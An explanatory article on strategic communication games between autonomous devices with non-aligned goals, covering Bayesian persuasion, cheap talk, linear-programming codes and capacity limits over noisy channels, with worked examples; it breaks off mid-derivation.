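# Communication between autonomous devices with different goals: games in which encoder and decoder are both players

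## The communication game and the terms it uses

Strategic communication takes place between a sender that has information and a receiver that acts on it, when the two rank the receiver's possible actions differently. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly among people and firms. Engineers began studying it for wireless devices in the 2010s, because devices that share a radio band often have different owners and purposes.

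Two neighbouring Wi-Fi access points can have partly conflicting goals. In this example, the first has measured the interference on a band, and the second must choose its transmit power on that band based only on what the first sends it. Both lose when their signals interfere heavily, but each does better if the other transmits at lower power. The first may therefore gain by overstating the interference, and the second may gain by discounting the report. Le Treust and Tomala (2018), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Strategic Communication*, call such objectives "neither aligned, nor antagonistic". Classical information theory covers the two extremes, in which a transmitter and a receiver share a goal, or a transmitter faces a jammer or an eavesdropper.

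### The model

*Information Design for Strategic Coordination of Autonomous Devices with Non-Aligned Utilities* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) sets out a version of the formal game, which has two players. The *encoder* observes data and sends a signal. The *decoder* receives the signal and acts.

1. Nature draws n source symbols U₁, …, Uₙ, independently and from one fixed distribution (an "i.i.d." source).
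2. The encoder sees the whole block of source symbols and picks a block of channel inputs X₁, …, Xₙ. Its strategy σ assigns to each source block a probability distribution over input blocks, so the encoder may randomise.
3. A memoryless channel turns each input x into an output y with probability T(y|x). "Memoryless" means that the noise on one symbol does not depend on the other symbols.
4. The decoder sees the outputs Y₁, …, Yₙ but not the source, and picks actions V₁, …, Vₙ according to its own strategy τ, which may also randomise.
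5. Each player receives the average, over the n symbols, of its own utility function: φ₁(u,v) for the encoder and φ₂(u,v) for the decoder.

The encoder's long-run utility is therefore the expected value of [φ₁(U₁,V₁) + … + φ₁(Uₙ,Vₙ)] / n, and the decoder's has the same form with φ₂. Both players know the source distribution, the channel and both utility functions. Saying that a player "wants" an action means only that its utility function is higher for that action. Neither X nor Y appears in the utilities, so signals affect utility only through the action they lead to. W stands for the message about a source symbol that a code conveys to the decoder after the decoder has dealt with the noise.

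*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) gives a simple example. A firm has many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and it knows which are which. Investors gain 1 by funding a good project, lose 7 by funding a bad one, and get 0 if they refuse. The firm gets 1 for every project the investors fund, good or bad.

In the other standard case the source is a number spread uniformly over [0,1]. The decoder pays a cost (V − U)², so it wants to match the source. The encoder pays (V − U − b)², where the bias b is the fixed distance between the two players' favourite actions. With b = 0.05 and a source value of 0.40, the decoder wants to act at 0.40 and the encoder wants it to act at 0.45. (A cost is a utility with the sign reversed.)

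### Beliefs, best responses and who commits

The decoder's *prior* is its probability for the source before any signal arrives, one half in the firm's case. Its *posterior* is the probability after the signal, which it computes by Bayes's rule. Suppose the firm uses a test that passes every good project and a third of the bad ones. A pass leaves the investor with a posterior of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4 that the project is good, and a fail leaves it with 0. Passes occur with probability 2/3, so the average posterior is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2, which is the prior. A set of posteriors whose average is the prior is called a *splitting*. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this averaging is the only restriction Bayes's rule imposes, since for every splitting there is a signal that produces it.

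A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's utility given what the other player does. An investor with belief p expects p − 7(1 − p) = 8p − 7 from funding, so it funds when p is above 7/8 and refuses when p is below. After a pass on the test above, it would expect to lose 1 by funding, so it refuses. For the quadratic cost, the decoder's best response is the posterior mean of the source.

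The investor is indifferent at a posterior of exactly 7/8. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, while Le Treust and Tomala assume that the decoder does whatever is worst for the encoder, so that their result holds however ties are broken. The choice of assumption matters little in the firm's case, since the firm can aim for a posterior slightly above 7/8.

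A player *commits* when it announces a strategy in advance and cannot depart from it afterwards. The second condition matters most because a player may later want to break its promise. A firm that has promised honest test results, for example, would still prefer its bad projects to pass when they are tested. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, the commitment comes from the law, because a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report its full outcome. For a device, the natural counterpart is a published code that it cannot alter from one message to the next.

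In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays a best response. If the firm commits to full honesty, the investor funds every good project and the firm gets one half per project, so its Stackelberg payoff is at least one half. In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody commits, and each strategy is a best response to the other. In one such equilibrium, the firm labels every project "good" and the investor refuses them all. Honest reports to a trusting investor do not form a Nash equilibrium, because the firm would start to call its bad projects good. Honest reporting also fails in the quadratic case, because the encoder adds 0.05 to each report if the decoder takes reports at face value.

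Le Treust and Tomala (2020), in *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication*, put the possible orders of commitment side by side:

- The encoder commits first. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*. The encoder picks its code knowing how the decoder will react to each posterior.
- The decoder commits first. It fixes its reaction to every channel output, and the encoder then chooses signals to suit itself. Economists know this as mechanism design, and information theorists as the mismatched rate-distortion problem.
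- Neither commits. This is *cheap talk*, in which messages are costless and unverifiable and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

Unless the follower has several equally good responses, a player never does worse by leading than in a Nash equilibrium, since it could commit to its equilibrium strategy. How much it gains depends on the utilities and the channel.

### Measuring the signal in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a source that takes two values with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This equals 1 bit at the investor's prior of one half, 0.811 bits at a belief of 3/4, and 0 when the investor is certain.

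*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the source U and the test result W, it is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posteriors: I(U;W) = 1 − (2/3 × 0.811) − (1/3 × 0) ≈ 0.459 bits per project. The two theories fit together well because the same posteriors determine both whether the investor funds a project and how much communication the firm needs.

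*Channel capacity* is the maximum mutual information I(X;Y) per channel use over all input distributions. A binary symmetric channel, which flips each transmitted bit with probability ε, has capacity 1 − H(ε), which is 0.714 bits at ε = 0.05 and 0.189 bits at ε = 0.25. With one channel use per project, the firm can send the test results reliably over the cleaner channel but not over the noisier one. Doing so requires *block coding*, in which the encoder encodes many source symbols together. If the firm sent each result as a single uncoded bit, the cleaner channel would flip one in twenty on average.

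### Equal utilities and opposed utilities

When φ₁ and φ₂ are the same function, there is no strategic problem. Le Treust and Tomala (2018) point out that the best the encoder can do by committing first is then what the two players could achieve by choosing σ and τ jointly. Claude Shannon solved this joint problem in 1948. If both players want the decoder to reproduce the source, it can do so with vanishing error if and only if the channel's capacity is at least the source's entropy H(U). *Joint Empirical Coordination of Source and Channel* (Le Treust, 2014) recovers this condition as a special case of a more general one. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, so one use of the channel with ε = 0.05 per toss is not enough, but two are. The code can compress the source first and then, in a separate stage, add redundancy against the noise.

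Even in the common-interest game, a Nash equilibrium can convey no information. If the decoder ignores the signal, the encoder loses nothing by sending noise, and if the signal is noise, the decoder is right to ignore it. Every cheap-talk game has such a *babbling equilibrium*. Lecture slides from Columbia University make the same point about a group hunt preceded by a vote, where the words "yes" and "no" are conventions and an equilibrium in which nobody heeds them still exists. Shannon's codes solve the common-interest game in the sense that they give its best equilibrium.

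When the utilities are exactly opposed, φ₁ = −φ₂, no equilibrium gives either player more than babbling does. The decoder can always ignore the signal and take the action that is best under its prior, which guarantees it some payoff v. The encoder can always send noise, which limits the decoder to v. So every Nash equilibrium gives the decoder v, the same payoff it would get without a signal.

Commitment does not help either side. The decoder's best achievable payoff is a convex function of its belief, so information from the encoder never lowers that payoff on average. The encoder's payoff is the negative of the decoder's and is therefore concave. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender whose payoff is concave in the receiver's belief does best by disclosing nothing.

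The order of commitment therefore affects the best attainable outcome only between the two extremes, as in the case of the firm and the investor.

### What a cooperating pair could reach

Before asking what selfish players will do, one can ask what the channel would permit if both followed instructions. Average utilities depend only on the empirical distribution, which is the frequency of each pair of source symbol and action. Suppose that six of twelve projects are good, and the investor funds those six and two of the bad ones. The empirical distribution is then 1/2 on (good, fund), 1/6 on (bad, fund) and 1/3 on (bad, refuse).

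*Empirical coordination* means having a code whose empirical distribution comes arbitrarily close to a chosen target, with high probability, as blocks grow long. Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009), in *Coordination Capacity*, settled which targets are reachable over an error-free link that carries R bits per symbol: those with I(U;V) at most R. Over a noisy channel the capacity takes the place of R. A joint behaviour of source and action is reachable if and only if

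I(U;V) ≤ max I(X;Y),

with the maximum over the distributions of the channel input.

To achieve the target, the players agree beforehand on a long list of action blocks, drawn at random with the target's frequencies for V. Given a source block, a random action block has the right joint frequencies with probability roughly 2 to the power −n·I(U;V), so a list slightly longer than 2 to the power n·I(U;V) almost surely contains a match. The encoder finds the match and sends its position in the list, using an ordinary error-correcting code. For a hundred projects and the behaviour just described, the list needs about 2⁴⁶ entries, whereas a full report on all hundred would need to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Conversely, the decoder's actions depend on the source only through the channel outputs, so they cannot carry more information about it than the channel delivers.

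Cuff and colleagues give an example in which coordination takes little communication. Nature assigns one of k tasks to the first node, and the second node must pick a different one. Naming the task would take log₂ k bits, but the theorem shows that only log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits are needed. That is 1 bit for two tasks, 0.585 for three and about 0.015 for a hundred. Without communication, the second node's action has to be independent of the first node's task.

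For the firm and the investor, the benchmark looks like this:

| Behaviour | Bits needed per project | Firm's utility | Investor's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund everything | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Fund all good projects and a third of the bad | 0.459 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Fund exactly the good projects | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An obedient pair could use any row that its channel allows, or a mixture of them. A self-interested investor would reject the second and third rows, because funding loses money at the beliefs those rows give it. The benchmark is the upper limit set by the channel, and incentives can only lower that limit.

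The theorem assumes that the source and the action are constrained but the signal is free. A radio's signal often matters too, because it interferes with others. Le Treust treats the harder problem, in which the signal is also constrained, for a decoder that acts only on past channel outputs. With a perfect channel, the condition becomes H(X|V) ≥ I(U;X,V), where H(X|V) is the uncertainty about the signal X that remains once the action V is known. If the source U is a fair coin, and the signal and action must both equal it at every step, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 bit, so the devices cannot achieve this. Each signal must match the current source symbol, so it cannot also carry information about the next one.

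The encoder must also see the block in advance. In *Coordination in State-Dependent Distributed Networks*, Larrousse, Lasaulce and Wigger (2015) study which pairs of average payoffs two agents with separate payoff functions can reach, without asking whether either agent would deviate. If the informed agent learns an i.i.d. state only as it occurs, and the other agent acts only on past outputs, communication achieves nothing because past signals carry no information about the current state. The loss can be small, since advance knowledge brought only a modest gain in their simulation of power control, where both transmitters shared the same payoff.

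Strong coordination is stricter. It requires the whole sequence of actions to look like random draws from the target, so that an observer cannot find patterns in it. Cervia (2018), in *Coordination of autonomous devices over noisy channels*, motivates it with airport security patrols, whose routes an adversary might learn to predict. For example, if the action copies a fair bit a quarter of the time and is otherwise blank, empirical coordination takes 0.25 bits of communication per symbol. Strong coordination at that rate also needs 0.811 bits per symbol of randomness that both nodes share. Empirical coordination is enough for players who care about average utility.

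### Where the subject came from

The game-theoretic work starts with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), which studied cheap talk with a one-dimensional source. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of the source into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the value falls in. The paper also showed that signals become more informative, in a certain sense, as the two players' preferences move closer together. Its existence theorem was correct, but the proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

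Kamenica and Gentzkow changed one rule in 2011 by letting the sender commit. In their courtroom example, 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. They also showed that, contrary to the 1982 result, closer preferences can reduce the amount of communication when the sender commits. The mathematics goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games in which one player knows more than the other.

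Control and information theorists added noise and rate limits to the problem. In *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2015) modeled it as a game between a leader and a follower. Their 2016 paper, *On the Role of Side Information In Strategic Communication*, extended the analysis to players with extra information of their own, for Gaussian variables and quadratic costs. Work on empirical coordination had shown how to replace an enormous set of block codes with a single condition on one source symbol and one action, but it assumed that the players share a utility function or follow instructions.

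Le Treust and Tomala combined the two lines of research in their paper on autonomous devices, presented at the Allerton Conference in September 2016. They kept the capacity condition, stated for the message W, and added the requirement that the decoder's action be a best response to the information in W.

Researchers still use the version in which the encoder leads. *Semantic Rate Distortion and Posterior Design* (February 2026) applies it to a rate-limited link whose two ends measure distortion differently. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (February 2026) classifies the game's outcomes as informative, non-informative or fully revealing. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (September 2026) considers a source with finitely many values and distinguishes the equilibrium codes that randomise from those that do not.

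## When the encoder announces its code first

In the simplest version of the encoder-first game, the channel delivers every message intact and allows at least as many messages as there are source symbols. Coding in blocks then gains nothing because, as Le Treust and Tomala note, solving n identical problems amounts to solving each one separately. It is therefore enough to study one source symbol U, one message W and one action V.

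### From a code to beliefs and back

A code specifies the probability Q(w|u) of sending message w when the source symbol is u. Together with the prior P(u), it determines how often each message occurs, λ(w), and what the decoder believes on receiving it, p(u|w):

λ(w) = Σᵤ P(u) Q(w|u)

p(u|w) = P(u) Q(w|u) / λ(w)

The *splitting lemma* is the result that a code exists for every splitting. For posteriors p(u|w) with weights λ(w), the code is

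Q(w|u) = λ(w) p(u|w) / P(u).

The right-hand side sums to P(u)/P(u) = 1 over the messages, so these are proper probabilities, and applying Bayes's rule to them gives the chosen posteriors. The encoder can therefore choose the decoder's beliefs first and work out the code afterwards.

For a source with two values, Le Treust and Tomala solve for the code explicitly. Let p be the prior probability that a project is good, and suppose the firm wants the favourable message to raise it to p₁ and the unfavourable message to lower it to p₂. Bad projects must then get the favourable message with probability (1 − p₁)(p − p₂) / [(1 − p)(p₁ − p₂)], and good projects must get the unfavourable one with probability p₂(p₁ − p) / [p(p₁ − p₂)]. With p = 1/2, p₁ = 3/4 and p₂ = 0, these probabilities are 1/3 and 0, which gives the test that passes every good project and a third of the bad ones.

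### The concave closure

Let f(p) be the encoder's expected utility when the decoder holds belief p and plays a best response. The encoder's expected utility from a code is the average of f over the posteriors the code produces. For the firm, f is a step function that equals 0 when the investor's belief is below 7/8 and 1 when it is above.

A graph of f shows the best splitting. A code with two messages picks two points on the graph, and its value is the height, at the prior, of the straight line that joins them. Codes with more messages reach every point directly above or below the prior in the convex hull of the graph. The best code reaches the upper edge of that hull, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below f. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this edge the *concave closure* and prove that its height at the prior is the encoder's best value. The encoder gains from signalling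 exactly when the closure lies above f at the prior.

For the firm, the upper edge rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 7/8, and is flat after that. Its height on the sloping part is 8p/7, so at the prior of one half the firm gets 4/7. The line touches the graph at beliefs 0 and 7/8, and these are the two posteriors to aim for. They average to one half if they have weights 3/7 and 4/7. The splitting lemma then gives the code:

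- Q("good" | good project) = (4/7 × 7/8) / (1/2) = 1
- Q("good" | bad project) = (4/7 × 1/8) / (1/2) = 1/7

Out of seven good projects and seven bad ones, the firm labels all the good ones and, on average, one of the bad ones "good". The investor funds all eight.

Silence gives the firm 0 and full disclosure gives it 1/2. The optimal code gets only one more project in fourteen funded than full disclosure does, but it lowers the investor's utility per project from 1/2 to 0, the same as under silence, because seven gains of 1 and one loss of 7 cancel out.

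### What optimal codes have in common

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of two features of the firm's code. First, when the investor refuses to fund a project, which is the worst outcome for the firm, the investor is certain that the project is bad. If the firm labelled some good projects "bad", it could relabel them "good", which would get more projects funded and make the label "good" more credible. Second, when the investor funds a project, it is only just willing to. If it strictly preferred to fund, the firm could label a few more bad projects "good" and still get them funded. In general, a decoder that takes the action worst for the encoder is certain that the action is right. At any posterior that rules nothing out, the decoder is indifferent between two actions, provided that the encoder benefits from signalling and there are no coincidences in the encoder's utility function.

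They also give a test for whether signalling helps at all, which does not require drawing the graph. Signalling can help only if there is some belief that the encoder, if it held that belief itself, would rather share than have the decoder take its default action, the one it takes under the prior. If such a belief exists and the decoder strictly prefers its default at the prior, then some code strictly benefits the encoder. The encoder can split the prior between the belief it wants to share and another so close to the prior that the decoder still takes its default action, so the encoder gains when the first belief results and loses nothing otherwise. With finitely many actions, the decoder has a strict preference at almost every prior.

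Full disclosure is optimal whenever f is convex. In the quadratic case, for example, the decoder acts at the posterior mean, so the encoder's expected cost is the posterior variance plus b². No code can affect b², because the decoder's action equals the source on average whatever the code. The encoder can only reduce the variance, and reporting the exact value reduces it to zero. With b = 0.05 and a uniform source, the encoder's cost is 0.0025 under full disclosure and about 0.086 if it reports nothing. The encoder therefore does best to report honestly despite its bias, which would make honest reports unstable without commitment.

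Graphs of f become hard to draw when the source has more than three values. If the encoder's payoff depends only on the posterior mean, one can plot it against the mean instead. This plot shows whether signalling helps, but it can overstate the gain. Suppose the source is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the decoder wants to match it, and the encoder's utility is the square of the action. The plot against the mean is a parabola, whose concave closure is 1 everywhere. But the encoder cannot persuade the decoder that the source is always −1 or 1, because it is 0 a third of the time. The encoder's best expected payoff is 2/3, which it gets from full disclosure.

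The encoder-first value is also useful when the encoder might not keep its promise. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other communication game with the same utilities and prior gives the encoder more, so the firm can't get more than 4/7 under any rules.

### When the decoder is indifferent

The firm gets exactly 4/7 only if the investor funds projects at the tie, a belief of exactly 7/8. For a decoder that breaks ties against the encoder, Le Treust and Tomala define the encoder's *robust payoff* as

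sup over codes σ of [ min over the decoder's best responses τ to σ of the encoder's expected utility ].

The firm can avoid the tie by aiming for a posterior of 7/8 + ε, which it can produce with probability 4/(7 + 8ε). With ε = 0.01, it passes about 13% of bad projects instead of 14.3%, and its payoff falls from 4/7 (about 0.571) to 0.565. By choosing a smaller ε, the firm can bring its payoff as close to 4/7 as it likes. The robust payoff is therefore also 4/7, although no single code attains it.

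This remedy can fail. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) alter the courtroom example so that the judge can impose either of two sentences on a guilty defendant and is indifferent between them. The prosecutor's utility is 1 for one sentence, −1 for the other and 0 for an acquittal, and the prior probability of guilt is 1/4. If the judge always chooses the sentence the prosecutor prefers, the best code produces posteriors of 0 and 1/2 and gives the prosecutor an expected utility of 1/2. If the judge chooses the other sentence, the same code gives −1/2, so the prosecutor does best by staying silent, which gives 0. Shifting the posterior slightly does not help, because the judge is indifferent between the sentences at every belief. The prosecutor's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

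Lipnowski and colleagues also show why such cases are rare. With finitely many source symbols and actions, ties do not affect the encoder's value if every action that is a best response at some belief is the only best response at some other belief. The investor meets this condition, since refusing is the only best response at belief 0 and funding is the only best response at belief 1. The judge's two sentences do not meet it, but almost any small change to the judge's utilities would fix this. When the condition holds, the decoder breaks ties in the encoder's favour in every equilibrium, because otherwise the encoder could do better by switching to a slightly different code.

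Whether tie-breaking matters also determines whether the encoder needs to know the decoder's utility function exactly. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study an encoder that knows each of the decoder's utilities only to within a small interval. They prove that, in finite games, the encoder loses almost nothing from this uncertainty if and only if tie-breaking does not matter. The result holds whether the encoder maximises its worst-case utility or minimises its worst-case regret.

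Suppose the investor's loss on a bad project lies between 6.9 and 7.1. The belief it needs in order to invest then lies between 0.873 and 0.877. A firm that uses the textbook code, which aims for exactly 7/8, gets nothing if the loss is really 7.1, because the investor then refuses every project. A firm that aims just above 0.877 gets 0.570 for any loss in this range, so the uncertainty barely lowers the payoff the firm can achieve.

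Gradwohl and colleagues give an example in which the value itself drops sharply. A recruiter can reject a job candidate or offer a short or long contract, which give the candidate utilities of 0, 0.1 and 1 respectively. The candidate is qualified with probability one half. Suppose the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts when it is certain the candidate is qualified, and prefers the short one at every other belief that leads to an offer. Full disclosure can then give the candidate an expected utility of 0.5. If the recruiter likes the long contract even slightly less, it never offers one, and the candidate's expected utility is at most about 0.067.

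### Finding the code by linear programming

The encoder needs at most one message per action. If two messages lead to the same action, it can merge them, since an action that is a best response at two beliefs is also a best response at any average of them. Each message can then be a recommendation that the decoder is willing to follow. By a geometric argument, the encoder also needs no more messages than there are source symbols, so the smaller of the two limits is always enough.

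This turns the search for a code into a linear program, which Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, take as their starting point. The unknowns are the probabilities q(v|u) of recommending action v when the source symbol is u:

maximise Σᵤ Σᵥ P(u) q(v|u) φ₁(u,v)

subject to

- Σᵤ P(u) q(v|u) [φ₂(u,v) − φ₂(u,v′)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions v and v′,
- Σᵥ q(v|u) = 1 for every u, and no q(v|u) is negative.

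The first set of constraints, called *obedience*, requires that a decoder told to take v cannot expect to do better with any v′.

For the firm, let g and h be the probabilities of recommending "fund" for a good and a bad project. The firm maximises (g + h)/2. The decoder obeys "fund" only if g ≥ 7h, and since g cannot exceed 1, the solution is g = 1 and h = 1/7. The value is again 4/7. The decoder also obeys "refuse", because every project that gets that recommendation is bad.

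Standard software solves such programs quickly when the lists of source symbols and actions are short. The firm's problem also stays easy with many projects, because the investor decides on each one separately. The problem becomes hard when a single decision depends on many uncertain quantities.

### Sources with many parts

Dughmi and Xu give an example with two stocks. Each stock's short-term return is independently 0 (low), 1 + ε (moderate) or 2 (high), with equal probability. An investor will buy one of the stocks and cares only about the short term. The adviser cares about the long term, in which only moderate stocks do well, so its utility is 1 if the investor buys a moderate stock and 0 otherwise. Silence and full disclosure both give the adviser an expected utility of 1/3. The optimal code recommends the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise recommends either at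 random. The investor follows the recommendation because the recommended stock has an expected return of 1 + 5ε/9, while the other has 1 + ε/9. The investor therefore buys a moderate stock whenever one exists, which happens with probability 5/9.

Two stocks of three types make nine source symbols. A device that must choose among twenty frequencies, each of which can be in three conditions, faces 3²⁰ of them, or about 3.5 billion, and the linear program has twenty unknowns for each. Whether there is a shortcut depends on the source:

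- **Independent and identically distributed parts.** There is an exact algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of actions. It relies on the fact that some optimal code treats all actions alike, so only the quality of the recommended action and that of the others matter. There is also a very simple approximation, in which the encoder marks each of the n actions HIGH or LOW separately, with probability 1/n of HIGH. At least one action is HIGH with probability 1 − 1/e (63%) or more, and the encoder gets at least that share of the optimum if utilities are nonnegative.
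- **Independent parts with different distributions.** Computing the optimal value is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether an encoder could still generate optimal recommendations one at a time without ever computing that value.
- **Any distribution from which the encoder can draw samples.** The encoder can solve the linear program on a random sample. It comes within a small amount of the optimum, in time polynomial in the number of actions and in the inverse of that amount. But the decoder may lose a similar amount by obeying.

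The sampling method therefore suits a decoder that ignores very small gains, but a strict maximiser might not follow its recommendations. Dughmi and Xu prove that any efficient method that uses only samples and comes close to the optimal value must sometimes give recommendations that the decoder would do noticeably better to disobey.

### Too few messages

If the encoder has fewer messages than it needs, it must also choose which actions to recommend. It could solve one linear program for each selection of actions, but with five messages and twenty actions there are already 15,504 selections.

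Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang (2016), in *Persuasion with Limited Communication*, show how much revenue a seller can lose when the encoder has too few messages. In their example, a seller sets a price for one buyer, and the encoder knows what the buyer would pay. That value is 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, except that the last two are equal. Every price in the list brings in the same expected revenue of 1, since doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. A fully informed seller charges exactly what the buyer would pay and earns n/2 + 1 on average. With M messages, each message adds at most 1, so the seller earns at most M. For n = 18, a seller earns at most 2 with two messages, compared with 10 when fully informed. The encoder in this example wants the seller to earn as much as possible, so conflicting goals do not cause the loss. An encoder that cares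 about the total gains from trade, which the seller does not, needs far fewer messages. A number proportional to log n · log(1/ε) is enough to secure a share 1 − ε of those gains.

Finding the best code with few messages can also be intractable. Dughmi and colleagues prove that, in general, even coming within any fixed factor of the optimal value is NP-hard. In the game behind the proof, the source symbol is one link in a known network, where a link may join several points. The decoder can either guess the link, and get 1 if it is right, or name a point, and get 1/d if the link touches that point, where d is the number of links there. The encoder gets the same as the decoder when the decoder names a point, but nothing when the decoder guesses a link. A useful message must therefore narrow the possibilities to the links at one point and no further, or the decoder will guess a link. With M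 messages, the encoder has to find M − 1 points that share as few links as possible. This is close to finding a large set of unconnected points in a graph, which is known to be hard to approximate.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and more regular problems are easier. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, consider sources in which every reordering of the actions' qualities is equally likely, as when the decoder cannot tell the options apart in advance. For many such sources, they compute the optimal code in polynomial time even when messages are scarce. With k messages for n actions, the encoder keeps at least k/n of the value it would get with unlimited messages, and in some cases only about that much. They also guarantee the encoder a constant share of the best value possible with k messages, starting at 37.5% for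 two messages, when the qualities are independent but differently distributed. This guarantee requires every message to leave the decoder at least as well off as its best uninformed choice, as happens when that choice has a fixed payoff.

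## What a noisy or narrow channel takes away

The firm's optimal code needs a link that delivers one intact label per project. If the link corrupts some labels, or carries fewer labels than there are projects, the firm must accept a lower payoff or find a better way to encode its reports jointly. Le Treust and Tomala worked out how much of the loss joint encoding can recover. In their model, the encoder observes n source symbols and uses the channel k times, where k may be smaller or larger than n.

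### One project, one noisy bit

Suppose the firm sends one bit per project over a binary symmetric channel with noise 1/4. Whatever code the firm uses, the investor receives "good" with probability at most 3/4 when the project is good and at least 1/4 when it is bad. The investor's belief after "good" is therefore at most (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/4) = 3/4. It needs a belief of 7/8 to fund a project, so it funds nothing and the firm gets 0.

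When the noise level ε is below 1/8, the firm does best to signal "good" for every good project and for just enough bad ones to bring the investor's belief down to 7/8. The investor then funds a share 4(1 − ε)/7 of the projects, which is 0.543 at ε = 0.05, compared with 0.571 over a perfect channel. At that noise level the firm mislabels only 9.5% of its bad projects, down from 14.3%, because the channel's errors mislabel others. As ε approaches 1/8, the firm has to report almost honestly and its payoff approaches one half, and above 1/8 the payoff is zero.

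The firm can crudely counter noise by repeating itself. At noise 1/4, if it sends each bit twice, two "good" outputs can raise the belief as high as 9/10. This gets 9/28 of the projects funded but uses the channel twice per project. If the firm has only one use per project, it can describe every second project this way and stay silent about the rest, which gets 9/56 of all projects funded, or about 0.161.

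Tsakas and Tsakas (2021), in *Noisy persuasion*, study a single problem over a noisy channel. In the courtroom example with symmetric noise, they find that the sender's payoff rises with the number of messages. They also find that extra noise sometimes helps the sender, because it can change the pattern of errors. For example, suppose the firm's channel turns half of all "good" signals into "bad" and never makes the opposite error. The firm then gets at most 4/7 × 1/2 ≈ 0.286. Now let extra noise turn one "bad" output in fourteen into "good". If the firm reports honestly, a good project produces "good" with probability 15/28 and a bad one with probability 2/28. The investor's belief after "good" is 15/17, or about 0.882, which is enough, and the firm gets 17/56 ≈ 0.304. Noise added to a perfect channel can't help an encoder that commits, since the encoder could add the same noise itself.

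### The capacity bound

For many problems at once, the answer depends on the channel only through its capacity C. Take f(p) as before, with ties broken against the encoder, and define B(P, c) as the best value of a splitting of the prior P that uses at most c bits:

B(P, c) = sup Σ λ(w) f(p_w)

subject to

- Σ λ(w) p_w = P,
- H(P) − Σ λ(w) H(p_w) ≤ c.

The second condition is the *information constraint*. Its left side is the mutual information I(U;W) between the source symbol and the message. Without this condition, B would be the value of the concave closure at the prior.

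Le Treust and Tomala prove that the encoder's robust payoff per problem is at most B(P, kC/n) for every n and k. They also prove that the best payoff converges to B(P, rC) as n and k grow with k/n approaching a fixed ratio r.

The upper bound follows from the *data-processing inequality*, the result that processing a signal cannot add information about its origin. Uⁿ, Xᵏ and Yᵏ denote the blocks of source symbols, channel inputs and channel outputs.

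1. The outputs depend on the source only through the inputs, so I(Uⁿ;Yᵏ) ≤ I(Xᵏ;Yᵏ).
2. The channel is memoryless, so k uses convey at most k times the capacity: I(Xᵏ;Yᵏ) ≤ kC.
3. The source symbols are independent, so the information that the outputs give about each symbol separately adds up to no more than the information about the whole block: I(U₁;Yᵏ) + … + I(Uₙ;Yᵏ) ≤ I(Uⁿ;Yᵏ).
4. Pick one position T at random from 1 to n, and let W be the pair (Yᵏ, T). Then I(U_T;W) is the average of the n terms in step 3, so it is at most kC/n.
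5. The decoder's utility is an average over problems, so in each problem it takes the best action given its belief about that symbol. The encoder's average payoff is therefore Σ λ(w) f(p_w) for the splitting that W produces. This splitting satisfies the information constraint with c = kC/n, so the payoff is at most B(P, kC/n).

The argument applies to every code and every block length. For k = n, Le Treust and Tomala add that an encoder can always place two codes end to end and get the payoff of each, so the long-block limit is also the best value over all block lengths.

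To approach the bound, the encoder uses the random list described earlier for cooperating pairs, with blocks of messages W in place of blocks of actions. The proof must also show that a self-interested decoder acts on these messages as intended, and the next section explains this step. For some Gaussian sources and channels, blocks do not help because single-symbol codes already reach the limit. Le Treust and Tomala expect an information constraint to hold when successive source symbols are correlated, but they leave the best payoff as an open problem.

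The theorem lets us compare noise and a limited number of messages by their effect on capacity. A perfect channel that carries one of m messages about n problems provides (log₂ m)/n bits per problem, and in the limit it is as valuable as a noisy channel with the same capacity. Extra noise can't raise the long-block limit because it can't raise capacity.

The decoder may also observe Z, a variable correlated with the source. Le Treust and Tomala show that the capacity constraint then applies to I(U;W|Z), the information that the message adds to Z. Observing Z can help the encoder, because the same capacity allows a wider range of beliefs, but it can also hurt the encoder by revealing something it would rather hide.

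### Long blocks at noise 1/4

With noise 1/4 and one channel use per project, the firm has 1 − H(1/4) = 0.189 bits per project. Three observations determine the best splitting:

- The firm should aim for a belief of 7/8 when it wants funding. A higher belief would occur less often and use more bits.
- It needs only one other belief, q. If two different beliefs lead to refusal, the firm can replace them with their average, which leaves its payoff unchanged and saves bits.
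- It should push q as low as the channel allows, because a lower q lets the belief of 7/8 occur more often.

If λ is the probability of the belief 7/8, the average belief and the average entropy give two equations:

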